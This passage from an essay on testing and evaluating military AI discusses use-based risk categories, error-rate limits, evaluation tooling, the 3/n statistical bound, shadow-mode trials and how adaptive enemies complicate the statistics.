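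It makes sense to spend the most effort on the most dangerous uses, but a model's risk category has to depend on its use rather than the type of software. The chatbot whose output nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship might have had 72 hours of automated checks if it was categorized as a chatbot, even though an analyst was using it to write intelligence. A force could prevent this by approving the chatbot only for low-risk tasks and blocking or monitoring other uses.

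*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* is stricter in principle. It calls for testers to keep the errors of generative AI in weapons and critical decision support within "negligible limits", which they must specify and assess. It also recommends caution, pause and review until states have more experience with military AI. But "negligible" could mean one error in 1,000 or one in a million, so testers would still have to choose a number.

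Better tools could make larger tests practical. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a request by the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for software that can test models continuously, including agents, models under attack and models working with people. Such software could run thousands of trials overnight, but it would save much less time when measuring how often supervisors catch errors, because people can review only so many cases in a shift.

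### Objections

Critics can reasonably say that tests don't sample the rare conditions of a major war. Nobody has hundreds of independent examples of a first day of fighting between large, modern militaries. Testers can recreate parts of one, such as jamming, smoke or a sudden flood of reports, and test a model under each many times, but they can't know whether they have left something out or how the parts will combine. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office accepts that testing of machine-learning systems has to continue after fielding, partly because no underlying theory predicts how a system will perform in conditions between those tested.

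This is a good reason to limit what a force claims about the model and where it uses it. If the target-recognition aid has passed tests only in clear daylight, the force should switch it off in smoke until there is evidence that it works there. The force should still run the tests that are possible, since a model that fails in daylight on a quiet range is unlikely to do better in a battle.

An adaptive enemy is a more serious problem for the statistics, because the 3/n rule assumes a fixed error rate and an enemy who exploits a weakness can raise it. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and search for weaknesses before and after fielding. Once the real enemy changes tactics, the force needs new trials. Until those are done, analysts should check more cases by hand. Separate intelligence is especially valuable for these checks, because netting that hides a launcher from the model may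 not hide its radio signals.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the ability to "test and refine systems in live environments" is one of the military's advantages. Shadow mode offers much of this benefit without exposing anyone to the model's errors, and it can start early. A busy road might carry 947 vehicles in a day, although identifying the ones the aid boxed would take longer.

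A commander with an urgent need could still use a model on less evidence, provided she knew how little she had. After 100 error-free trials, the upper bound on the model's error rate is about 3 percent. If analysts catch at least 80 percent of the errors, up to 0.6 percent of cases could still be wrong. If her unit's current method is wrong in 2 percent of the same cases and the model makes grave errors no more often, using the model early may well save lives. If nobody has measured the current method's error rate, she cannot tell whether waiting or going ahead is more dangerous.
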